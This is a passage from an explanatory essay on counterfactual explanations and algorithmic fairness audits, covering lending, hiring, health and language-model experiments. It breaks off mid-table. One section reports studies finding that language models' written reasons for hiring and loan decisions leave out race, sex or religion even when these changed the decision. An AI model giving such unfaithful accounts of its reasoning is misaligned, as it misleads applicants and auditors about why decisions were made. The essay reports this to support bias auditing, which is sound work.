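- If you were a man, you would have been offered an interview.
- If you were a white man, you would have been offered an interview.

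Changing only an applicant's race or only their sex may leave a decision the same, even when changing both would reverse it. Suppose an employer's model requires ten points for an interview, and gives three points for being white and three for being a man. A Black woman with five points would have eight as a white woman or as a Black man, so neither change alone would get her an interview. As a white man she would have eleven and would get one. Huang and Grote think this last counterfactual is enough to entitle her to contest the decision.

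To rule out this kind of discrimination, someone has to check every combination of attributes. If each attribute has two possible values and there are *n* of them, the number of combinations is

$$2^n - 1$$

This gives three checks for two attributes, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Attributes such as ethnicity and religion have more than two values, which raises the number further.

Huang and Grote worry that this makes counterfactuals expensive. A firm could probably run a thousand cases through most models at little cost, so the applicant has the greater problem. She cannot read a thousand statements, and Huang and Grote's own proposal would let her ask the model only a limited number of questions. She would need fewer questions if she could see her score as well as the decision. Changing only her race would raise her score from five to eight, which reveals the effect of race even though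 she would still be rejected.

Checking only protected attributes can also miss cases like those of Persons 3 and 4. If a place had required an average score, being white would not have been enough for either of them without a better exam result. Race can combine with exam scores, grades and other ordinary features in too many ways to check one by one.

### A different question: counterfactual fairness

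Counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is easy to confuse with counterfactual explanations because of its name. As Wachter and colleagues describe it, the criterion requires that a decision stay the same if the person had belonged to another race or sex. Counterfactual explanations work in the opposite direction, starting from a different decision, and they are not a test that a model can pass or fail.

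The two also differ in how they treat a person's other attributes. According to *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), Kusner and colleagues define their criterion with structural causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how some facts influence others. If race affects income in such a model, changing a person's race also changes her income. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) also stresses that changing a protected attribute can alter features that seem neutral.

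Suppose a bank's model uses only income and approves anyone who earns at least £35,000. A Black applicant earns £30,000, and a causal model implies that she would have earned £36,000 if she had been white, because employers in her field discriminate. If we change only her race, the bank still refuses her. To test for counterfactual fairness, we also have to raise her income to £36,000. The bank would then approve her, so its model fails the criterion.

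This verdict depends on the extra £6,000. If the causal model put the difference at £4,000, the bank's model would pass in her case. Nobody can observe what she would have earned, and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* warns that accurate causal models are difficult to build. Instead of relying on a single counterfactual, one alternative that *Counterfactual Situation Testing* describes is to compare the decisions received by many people in the data who resemble the person complaining, some from her group and some from outside it.

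Some philosophers have a more basic objection to changing race while holding everything else fixed. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that social categories such as race often cannot be manipulated in this way, so statements about what would have happened to a person of another race may not be clearly true or false. Hu (2023) holds that race partly consists of social facts. On that view, living in a certain part of a segregated city may be part of what being Black means there, rather than a separate fact that goes with it. Changing the applicant's race but keeping her address, school and work history would not describe the same woman as a white person, because it would keep too much of what made her Black in that society.

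This objection weakens a finding that race made no difference more than a finding that it did. If changing the race ticked on a bank's form changes the decision, the model treats applicants differently according to that box. An applicant can complain about that without knowing what her life would have been like if she were white. If the decision stays the same, Hu's view still gives a reason for concern, because the model may respond to her address, school and work history.

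### Do explanations help people notice bias?

A person also has to recognise the signs of bias in an explanation. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people do. They asked 350 participants to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each applicant's profile included a prediction from an AI system, which predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men but only 40% of the women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the system's bias against women came from how it treated women's colleges. Within each group, some also saw a chart of how strongly each feature had influenced the prediction.

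Participants whose charts included gender rated the system 0.89 points less fair than participants without charts did. The ratings did not differ reliably when the charts included the university (p = 0.22). The charts therefore helped people notice direct bias but not bias through a proxy.

In both cases, however, the charts made participants' own decisions less fair. Participants became less likely to predict that women would repay on time, by 13 percentage points in the gender case and seven in the university case, while their predictions for men did not change reliably. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the system's predictions. Some participants described women's colleges as bad universities after seeing that the system counted them against applicants.

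Later in the experiment, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the system favoured men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Among participants who saw charts that included universities, both disclosures together lowered fairness ratings by 0.66 points and raised the rate of favourable predictions for women by ten percentage points. This roughly offset the harm the charts had done. Participants who received charts and both disclosures did not treat men and women reliably more equally than those who received no charts or disclosures.

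People can miss even direct and extreme discrimination. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 participants a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time, but only because most candidates pass. Predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time.

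Each participant judged eight candidates. Of the 28 participants who saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a few facts about the model's origin, 12 reported a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups that also saw accuracy figures. Nobody in any group fully worked out the rule. Participants who saw the most information, including charts and similar candidates, agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. All the extra information was accurate but irrelevant to the model's fairness.

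Counterfactuals might have done better here, but Correll and colleagues did not test them. Their model uses only race and gender, so any counterfactual without unnecessary changes would mention one of them. A Black man would learn that he would have passed if he had been white, or if he had been a woman.

The few experiments that did use counterfactuals had mixed results. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge the fairness of a model trained on the COMPAS criminal records. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that counterfactuals influenced people's responses more than three other kinds of explanation, though the test used few materials. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), counterfactuals exposed sexist decisions less effectively than either showing how much each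 feature contributed to the score or using a transparent algorithm. Women in that study noticed the sexism more than men did, whereas Goyal and colleagues found no reliable difference between male participants and others.

These results may differ because the counterfactuals are very different. Readers can easily notice possible gender bias in one that says "if you had been a man", but not in one that mentions only income. *NoMatterXAI* (2024) tries to address this with "alterfactual" explanations, which describe changes that would leave a prediction the same. Participants compared pairs of text classifiers with measured gender biases of 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%, and the explanations helped them tell which of each pair was less biased. But the paper states that individual predictions cannot establish how biased a model is.

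Another approach is to show people a measure of the bias. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to make parole decisions alone, with an AI system's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of simulated figures for the system's ethnic bias. With the display, participants showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone, but only marginally less than with just the recommendations. Since the researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance, much of the improvement may have come from the recommendations. The display also described how the system treats whole groups, which a counterfactual about one person does not do.

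## Why can statistical bias not be read from counterfactuals, even from many?

Evidence that a lender disadvantages a group is usually a difference between rates, such as the shares of Black and white applicants it approves. A counterfactual contains no rates, so researchers have tried computing counterfactuals for thousands of people and comparing them between groups. Whether this works depends on what they add to the counterfactuals.

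### What measures of group fairness require

Demographic parity holds if a lender approves the same share of each group. The impact ratio expresses how far a lender is from that:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{group B})}{\Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{group A})}$$

Group A is the group with the highest approval rate. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes the four-fifths rule, the dominant American test for adverse impact, under which any other group's approval rate should be at least 0.8 times Group A's.

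Error-rate parity holds if the lender's mistakes are equally common in each group. The lender can make two kinds of mistake, refusing people who would repay and approving people who would default. Equalized odds, a strict version of the criterion, requires the rate of each to match across groups. Calibration holds if the model's scores match actual repayment rates in each group, so that about 80% of the applicants given an 80% chance of repaying do repay.

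| Measure | Group labels | Decisions or scores for all applicants | True outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | needed | needed | not needed |
| Impact ratio | needed | needed | not needed |
| Error-rate parity | needed | needed | needed |
| Calibration | needed | needed | needed |

A random sample of applicants can represent all of them. But a counterfactual such as "with £30,000 you would have had the loan" gives the decisions for one real applicant and one imaginary one. It does not show which group the real applicant belongs to, what happened to anyone else, or whether anybody repaid.

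### The same rule in two towns

Suppose a lender never sees applicants' race and approves everyone who earns at least £30,000. In each of two towns, 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town one | 600 | 300 | 0.5 |
| Town two | 600 | 600 | 1 |

In both towns, the lender tells an applicant who earns £25,000, whichever group she belongs to, that she would have got the loan with £30,000. This explanation is true, and it gives the smallest change that would have got her the loan. Yet the lender approves group A twice as often as group B in town one, and both groups at the same rate in town two.

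Even if the lender published its rule, she could not work out either ratio. She could predict the lender's decision about anyone whose income she knew, but demographic parity depends on the population as well as the model, and the towns differ only in how many members of each group earn £30,000. An auditor with a list of decisions and group labels could calculate both ratios without knowing that the lender looks at income.

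The same is true of a lender that does use race. Suppose it requires an income of £30,000 from group A and £31,000 from group B. A counterfactual could show an applicant from group B who earns £30,500 that she would have got the loan had she been in group A. How many others were refused a loan for this reason depends on how many members of group B earn between £30,000 and £31,000, which could be five or two hundred.

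Wachter and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how counterfactuals could help to enforce fairness, and equally unclear whether any explanation of individual decisions could. They cited work by Grgić-Hlača and others in which models that relied mainly on features people considered fair became less accurate and slightly more racist. The example of the two towns supports their doubt, because the slope of the lender's score at £25,000, or a rule that it refuses everyone below £30,000, would also be the same in both towns.

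### Who would have repaid?

An impact ratio of 0.5 does not prove that the lender in town one is unfair, because fewer people in group B might be able to repay. To check this, we need to know what each applicant would have done with a loan. Suppose these are the facts:

| Town one | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 540 | 270 |
| Approved, would default | 60 | 30 |
| Refused, would repay | 40 | 210 |
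| Refused, would default | 360 | 490 |

The lender refuses 40 of the 580 people in group A who would repay, or 6.9%. In group B, it refuses 210 of 480, or 43.8%. Its income threshold excludes many people with low incomes who would repay, most of them in group B. None of them could discover this from a counterfactual, because an applicant on £25,000 who would repay receives the same counterfactual as one who would default.

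The measures can also conflict. If the lender could foresee repayment perfectly, it would approve 580 people from group A and 480 from group B. Its error rates would be zero in both groups, but the impact ratio would be 0.83 instead of 1. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* notes that demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration are in general incompatible, so an auditor has to decide which matters in a given case.

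A real auditor could not fill in the whole table either because, as the same paper points out, lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they approve. In town one, 540 of the lender's 600 borrowers in group A and 270 of its 300 borrowers in group B repaid. That is 90% of each group, so the lender would appear to treat the groups equally. The whole difference lies among the people it refused, for whom it has no repayment data. It could learn more by lending to a random sample of them, but it would have to accept the extra defaults.

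This weakness affects statistical audits as much as explanations. It does not affect the impact ratio, which requires no outcome data, and that is one reason auditors report the ratio so often.

### How many decisions make a fair comparison?

Approval rates in a small sample can differ by chance. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

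where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true approval rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are really equal, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. To distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 50%, an auditor needs about 385 people per group. Distinguishing 60% from 55% takes about 1,530 per group, whereas 40 would be enough for the difference between 60% and 30% in town one.

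Measuring error rates requires larger samples, because a test for wrongful refusals can count only people who would have repaid. Fewer than half of the applicants from group B in town one would have repaid, so an auditor who needed 385 such people would have to start with about 800 applicants.

Even a large collection of explanations is not enough to establish statistical bias. Suppose a consumer organisation obtains the explanation given to every refused applicant in town one, along with each person's group. It has 400 explanations from group A and 700 from group B. It could hold exactly the same collection in a town where 1,750 people from group B had applied and the lender had refused 40% of each group. Without the number of applicants from each group, the organisation cannot tell whether the lender's impact ratio is 0.5 or 1.

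The collection is even less representative if people have to request their explanations, since those who suspect discrimination are probably more likely to ask. Wachter and colleagues wanted firms to explain favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, which would solve part of this problem. If every applicant received an explanation and sent it to the organisation with her group label, the organisation could calculate the ratio by counting approvals, without using the counterfactuals.

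### Burden and what it leaves out

Pooled counterfactuals do contain one thing that a list of approvals lacks, which is how far each refused person was from approval. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, use this to define the burden on a group $g$ as the average distance from its members to their counterfactuals:

$$\text{Burden}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in g}\,[\,d(x, c^*)\,]$$

Here $c^*$ is the closest counterfactual the search finds for the person $x$. Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on Adult, a widely used set of about 49,000 US census records, with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated a lower-income prediction as the unfavourable decision and computed a counterfactual for everyone in the training data who received it. Burden was higher for Black people and for people recorded as "Other" than for the remaining racial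 groups. The researchers concluded that the model could be unfair to both groups.

This is a real comparison between groups, but it required more than the explanations. The researchers also had three things that a refused applicant lacks: a dataset that records everyone's race, the ability to query the model about anyone in it, and counterfactuals found by the same method for every person.

Burden also measures something different from the impact ratio. Suppose the refused applicants in town one earn £25,000 on average in both groups. The burden is then £5,000 for each group, although the lender approves group A twice as often.

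The two measures can disagree about which group is treated worse. Another lender might have 1,000 applicants from each group. It refuses 100 people from group A, all of whom earn £10,000 too little. It refuses 400 from group B, of whom 100 earn £10,000 too little and 300 earn £1,000 too little. The burden on group B is £3,250, less than a third of the £10,000 burden on group A, because the near misses lower the average. Judged by burden, the lender is harder on group A, but it refuses four times as many people from group B.

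Something similar may have happened in an audit by Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) using *FACEGroup*, a method they earlier called FGCE. The method connects real cases in a network of small, feasible steps, so nobody becomes younger or changes race, and a counterfactual counts only if the person can reach it through these steps. The method then looks for a small set of counterfactuals that covers a whole group, and records how many it needs and how far the worst-placed member has to go.

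On the Adult records, the refused men needed 12 counterfactuals and the refused women needed nine. The greatest distance was 1.04 for men and 0.93 for women. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe this as a systemic disadvantage for men in reaching full coverage. But Barach reports that 30.4% of the men in these records have a high income, compared with 10.9% of the women, so a model trained on the records would normally favour men.

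The method concentrates on the people who are hardest to help. When the researchers required the counterfactuals to serve only half or three quarters of each group, the distances for women and men were almost the same (0.22 and 0.20 for half, 0.28 and 0.30 for three quarters). The largest distance in a group also tends to grow with its size, and two thirds of the records belong to men. The audit also excluded everyone without a feasible counterfactual, who may be the worst off. Its finding about race is more informative, because the Black subgroup faced the greatest distance among both women and men.

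Fragkathoulas and colleagues also specify whose counterfactuals an auditor should compute. For demographic parity, they use the members of a group whom the model refused. For error rates, they use only those it refused wrongly, so the auditor must know the true outcomes before searching for counterfactuals.

*Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals* (2022) therefore reports both the share of wrongful refusals and the burden on the people wrongly refused. In town one, the wrongly refused members of each group might be £5,000 short on average. The burdens would then be equal, and the disparity would appear only in the error rates of 6.9% and 43.8%, which do not depend on any counterfactual.

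### When the verdict depends on the definition

Supporters of these methods do not generally present them as a substitute for comparing approval rates. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fairness of prediction from fairness of recourse, which requires that refused people in each group have equally good chances of changing the decision. Fairness of recourse is worth knowing about in its own right, because two groups can have equal approval rates even when the refused members of one need years to qualify and those of the other need weeks.

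In one example, a model refuses promotion to ten employees, five from each of two races. The company employs equal numbers of both races and promotes them at the same rate. The average cost of reaching the decision boundary, called burden, is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, which suggests bias against the second. But the second average includes one person with a cost of 6, while the other four members of the group have costs of 2 or less. If changes that cost more than 2 are unrealistic, 80% of the second group can still get promoted and only 60% of the first. By this measure the first group is at a disadvantage, although the employees and the decisions are the same.

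Kavouras and colleagues therefore propose several definitions of fair recourse. Their software, FACTS, looks for combinations of features that are common among refused people, such as married clerical workers with full-time jobs. It then tries the same changes on the men and women in each subgroup and records how many would get a favourable decision. Because each change is assigned the same difficulty for everyone in a subgroup, an error in estimating that difficulty affects both sexes equally. Some of the definitions ignore difficulty and count how many changes would help a sufficient share of each sex.

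They applied FACTS to a logistic regression trained on the Adult records. Each of the three subgroups in the table ranked first for unfairness under one of the definitions. The first two verdict columns compare the smallest change that would help 70% or 30% of each sex, and the last compares the average size of the change needed among the people who could be helped.

| Subgroup | 70% of each sex | 30% of each sex | Average cost |
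|---|---|---|---|
| White, never married, in their forties, living outside a family | biased against men | fair | fair |
| White, married, full-time clerical workers in private firms | biased against women | fair | biased against women |
| Salespeople in their forties | fair | biased against women | fair |

The salespeople count as fairly treated in the first column because no change helped 70% of either sex. With the threshold at 30%, moving into management met it for the men, helping 39.7% of them, but no change the software tried helped as many as 30% of the women.

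Kavouras and colleagues see the disagreement between definitions as a strength, because each describes a different difficulty and an auditor can choose the one that fits the purpose. This is reasonable if the auditor chooses in advance. A firm that can choose after seeing the results could almost certainly find a definition under which a given subgroup looks fairly treated.

The results also show why sample size matters. In the first subgroup, getting married would have changed the prediction for 70.5% of the women, while no change would have done so for as many as 70% of the men. The software gave this an infinite unfairness score, although the shares of women and men who could be helped differed by only 11 percentage points. Each of these subgroups contains fewer than 200 men and fewer than 200 women, and reliably detecting a difference between 70% and 59% takes about 290 of each. FACTS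 ranks more than 10,000 subgroups by the size of the difference, so chance alone will produce some large differences.

### The search can create a difference

A burden measured with poor counterfactuals may reflect the search for them more than the model. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, describe two groups that are equally far from the decision boundary. If the software finds a direct route for one group and a roundabout route for the other, the measured burdens will differ and an auditor will report a bias that does not exist. A roundabout route for a group that is closer to the boundary can also hide a real bias. Counterfactuals that work for only a few members of a group can mislead in the same two ways.

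Ley and colleagues conclude that a reliable comparison needs counterfactuals that require as little change as possible and work for as many people as possible. Methods can rarely guarantee this, as the hardness results for nearest counterfactuals show. Their method gives a whole group one direction of change, such as more income and less debt in fixed proportions, and calculates how far each person has to move in that direction. An auditor can then compare the distances for, say, women and men. This is much faster than earlier methods, some of which took over three hours on small datasets, but the result still depends on how good the chosen direction is for each group.

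The problem is worse if the auditor has to rely on explanations the firm has already sent. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) train software to produce counterfactuals that offer different groups similar chances and similar choices. They intend it for models that are already fair, to prevent the explanations from introducing a new inequality. But a firm could use the same technique with a model that refuses one group far more often, and its explanations would still look even across groups. An auditor should therefore compute the counterfactuals independently, which requires access to the model.

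### Which features appear in each group's explanations?

An auditor can compare the features that counterfactuals change instead of comparing distances. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2024) counts how often each feature appears in the explanations for the protected group and for everyone else. According to *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), the method treats counterfactuals that change only the protected attribute as a sign of explicit bias. To find implicit bias, the auditor removes that attribute, retrains the model and looks for other features that appear more often in one group's explanations. If postcode appears in 40% of the explanations for Black applicants and 5% of those for white applicants, it may be a proxy for race.

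This is a good way to find out where a disparity might come from, and its inventors suggest that policymakers could use the results to decide whether the disparity is justified. But it cannot establish that there is a disparity in approvals. In town one, every counterfactual changes only income, for both group A and group B, so the frequencies are identical even though the impact ratio is 0.5.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* compares how a model weighs features for similar people in different groups. For each person, the software finds the most financially similar member of the other group who has the same recorded outcome. It then calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score. If the model makes the same decision about both people but for different reasons, the paper counts this as hidden bias.

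On the Adult records, an ordinary neural network showed hidden bias between women and men in 68% of cases. One established method for equalising error rates reduced the error gap from 0.12 to 0.05 but raised the share of hidden bias to 93%. The paper's own method, which penalises the network during training for treating matched people differently, reduced hidden bias to 1% and the error gap to 0.06. On 1,000 German credit records, three established methods showed hidden bias in about 90% of cases. None of them reduced the error gap by much, and one increased it, so they are poor examples of models that are fair in their outcomes but unfair in their reasoning.

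If these results hold up, equal rates are not enough for fairness, and an audit of rates alone can miss something important. But equal reasoning is not enough either, as the researchers acknowledge. The lender in town one, for example, gives income the same weight for everyone and would have no hidden bias. The researchers measured the gaps in approvals and errors by counting decisions, with group labels and recorded outcomes for everyone in the test data, rather than by using explanations.

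They also tested their method on American mortgage records from 2024, where the ordinary network's error gap between white and non-white applicants was only 0.006. Such public records show whether a lender granted a loan, but not whether the borrower repaid it, so the small gap presumably means that the network imitated past lenders about equally well for both groups. Even if those lenders discriminated, a network that imitated them perfectly would have no errors, and therefore no error gap.

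### Adding up individual bias

Barach's hiring audit is an attempt to connect single decisions directly to the impact ratio. The software changes a candidate's protected attributes to those of a privileged group, reruns the model and records how much the score changes. It flags the decision if the outcome changes too. Barach had no access to commercial hiring systems and instead trained logistic regressions on the Adult records and the COMPAS criminal records, with the protected attributes among the inputs.

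| | Adult, sex | Adult, race | COMPAS, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.078 | 0.386 | 0.645 |
| Difference in rates of favourable decisions | 17.0 points | 8.7 points | 27.2 points |
| Difference in average score change | 15.4 points | 7.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Impact ratio after correcting flagged decisions | 0.449 | 0.582 | 0.703 |

The score changes have the right direction in all three cases but not the right size, although according to Barach they add up to the known disparity between groups. COMPAS has the largest difference in favourable decisions but by far the smallest difference in score changes, so someone who knew only the score changes would conclude that the COMPAS model was the least unequal of the three. The impact ratios come from counting decisions by group, as in any other audit.

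The ratio shows that many women are losing out, but the score changes are more useful for finding which decisions to reconsider. On the Adult records, 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that would have been favourable without the influence of the protected attributes. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of these cases, compared with 6% for a random 5%.

Correcting every flagged decision did not bring any of the ratios up to 0.8. On the Adult records, the ratio for sex would improve partly because the model would reject more men. The software flagged 8.0% of all decisions there. Rejections that would become favourable made up 0.9% of all decisions, so the other 7.1% must have been favourable decisions that would become rejections. Barach's figures imply that the correction would raise the share of women with a favourable decision from about 1.4% to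 3.6% and cut the share of men from about 18% to 8%.

Barach attributes the remaining disparity to features such as education and working hours, which the audit treats as legitimate but which also differ between the groups. Income plays the same role in town one. The audit would flag nobody there, because changing an applicant's race would not change any decision, but the lender would still approve group A twice as often as group B.

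## What do interpretability and fairness audits supply that counterfactuals do not?

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use commercial software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital. The product's model gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

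A patient just below the cut-off could have received a true counterfactual explanation, such as "one more hospital stay last year would have got you into the programme". The model did not use race, so Black and white patients with the same records would have received the same explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues still found a large racial bias, using information that no counterfactual contains.

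### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. They compared the health of patients the model had given the same score. If the score measured how much care people needed, patients with equal scores should have been about equally ill, whatever their race. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

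To estimate how the bias affected admission to the programme, the researchers simulated a model without it. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias came from training the model to predict the next year's medical costs. It did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination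 by doctors.

Even a large number of counterfactuals could not have exposed this, because they vary a model's inputs, and the target it is trained to predict is not an input. A patient told that higher medical bills would have got her into the programme might have become suspicious, but a model trained to predict illness could also use past bills. The decisive evidence was how ill people turned out to be, which is not part of the model.

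Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each score level, the figure would have been 18.3%.

### Complaints about the Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card gave him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the regulator examined both the individual complaints and the bank's decisions as a whole.

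The regulator asked Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, to explain its decision about each person who had complained. In every case the bank could name lawful factors, such as credit score, debt or missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

The regulator also used regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants to estimate whether women and men with similar credit characteristics received different decisions, and found that their outcomes were similar. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of a neutral policy with unlawfully unequal effects, but it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

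The individual explanations alone could not have shown whether the bank discriminated, because a bank that did could also have named a lawful factor for every woman it refused, as in Asher and colleagues' example. The people who complained were also not a random sample of applicants. The regression, however, could not reveal an error in one woman's records.

The regression also does not show whether women and men did equally well overall. It compares people with similar credit characteristics, and so treats differences in those characteristics as legitimate. If women have shorter credit histories because their husbands' names are on the mortgages, they could receive lower limits on average without the analysis detecting a problem. The regulator notes that women and minorities in the United States still generally qualify for less credit, at higher cost. Its account of the analysis does not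 give the size of any remaining difference, so outsiders cannot judge how close the result was.

### Testing language models with matched applications

An auditor without a company's records can test its hiring with invented applicants. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this by sending employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés with distinctively Black or distinctively white names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the test with 14 language models in place of the employers.

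For real entry-level jobs, they made 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should advance to a phone interview. Most pairs received the same answer twice, so the racial gap depends only on the pairs that did not:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{n_W - n_B}{N}$$

Here $n_W$ is the number of pairs in which only the candidate with the white name advanced, $n_B$ is the number in which only the candidate with the Black name did, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, $n_W$ was 953 and $n_B$ was 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. An earlier field experiment with large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

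Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no reliable difference. Most of the 13 also favoured women.

Each pair with different answers is a counterfactual that changes only the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names overall, but in 443 pairs a candidate rejected with a white name would have advanced with a Black one. A candidate from either group could therefore be told, truthfully, that they missed an interview because of their name, but they couldn't tell from this which group the model disadvantaged overall.

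Many of these reversals may have little to do with race. The small model Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of the differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that rank applicants can react about as strongly to changes unrelated to race or sex as to changes that signal them. When a single decision changes with the name, the model may simply be unstable, but an auditor with thousands of pairs can check whether the changes mostly go in one direction.

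Gao and colleagues needed only the access available to paying customers, without a developer's cooperation or information about real applicants. They tested models that employers might use, but an actual employer would add its own instructions and information.

Adding details about the employer to a hiring prompt can change the result of a fairness test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real résumés with different names and instructions not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When the prompt also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from about 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates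 or women.

The direction of a gap can also depend on which output the auditor examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. The male versions received estimates that were 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average in all ten combinations of model and role. An auditor might conclude that language models tend to favour women after looking only at interview invitations, or men after looking only at salaries.

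### Do the stated reasons mention race or sex?

Language models can also write reasons for their decisions, which seems to provide the rationale that a counterfactual lacks. An auditor can test these reasons using matched applications, because the auditor already knows whether the name affected the decision.

Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of three commercial models in settings where the models' decisions showed a significant gap. Neither a keyword search nor a review by another model found any justification that mentioned race or sex. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Its reasoning never acknowledged this.

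In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched more widely by using software to suggest features that might affect a decision, add them to applications or remove them, and count how often the decision changed. They then checked whether the model's reasoning cited the feature. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The model's reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where that sentence changed the decision. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Someone who read only the refusal would have thought the applicant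 had too much debt.

Models sometimes mention the features that influence them in their reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded a feature from their results if the reasoning cited it in more than 30% of the relevant cases, and this removed many features that affected decisions. Some of the influences they found may also be legitimate, such as a preference for candidates who speak Spanish. Still, models omit influential features often enough that an employer cannot treat reasoning that does not mention race as evidence that race played no part.

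### Can a language model predict what would change its answer?

A language model can generate a counterfactual about its own output, for example that it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if a patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. A search algorithm tests its counterfactuals on the model, but the language model's counterfactual is only a prediction until someone runs the model on the changed case.

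In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked such predictions for seven models. The models had to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could run every combination through each model and find the nearest counterfactual exactly. They asked for counterfactuals both with and without an instruction to make the smallest possible change.

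The table gives the results for o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Overshoot is how much further the model's counterfactual was from the original case than the nearest counterfactual was, on a scale where 1 is the greatest distance between any two cases. It is calculated only for answers that reversed the prediction.

| Results for o3 | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change: overshoot | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
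| Any change: exactly the nearest | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest change: overshoot | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smallest change: exactly the nearest | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

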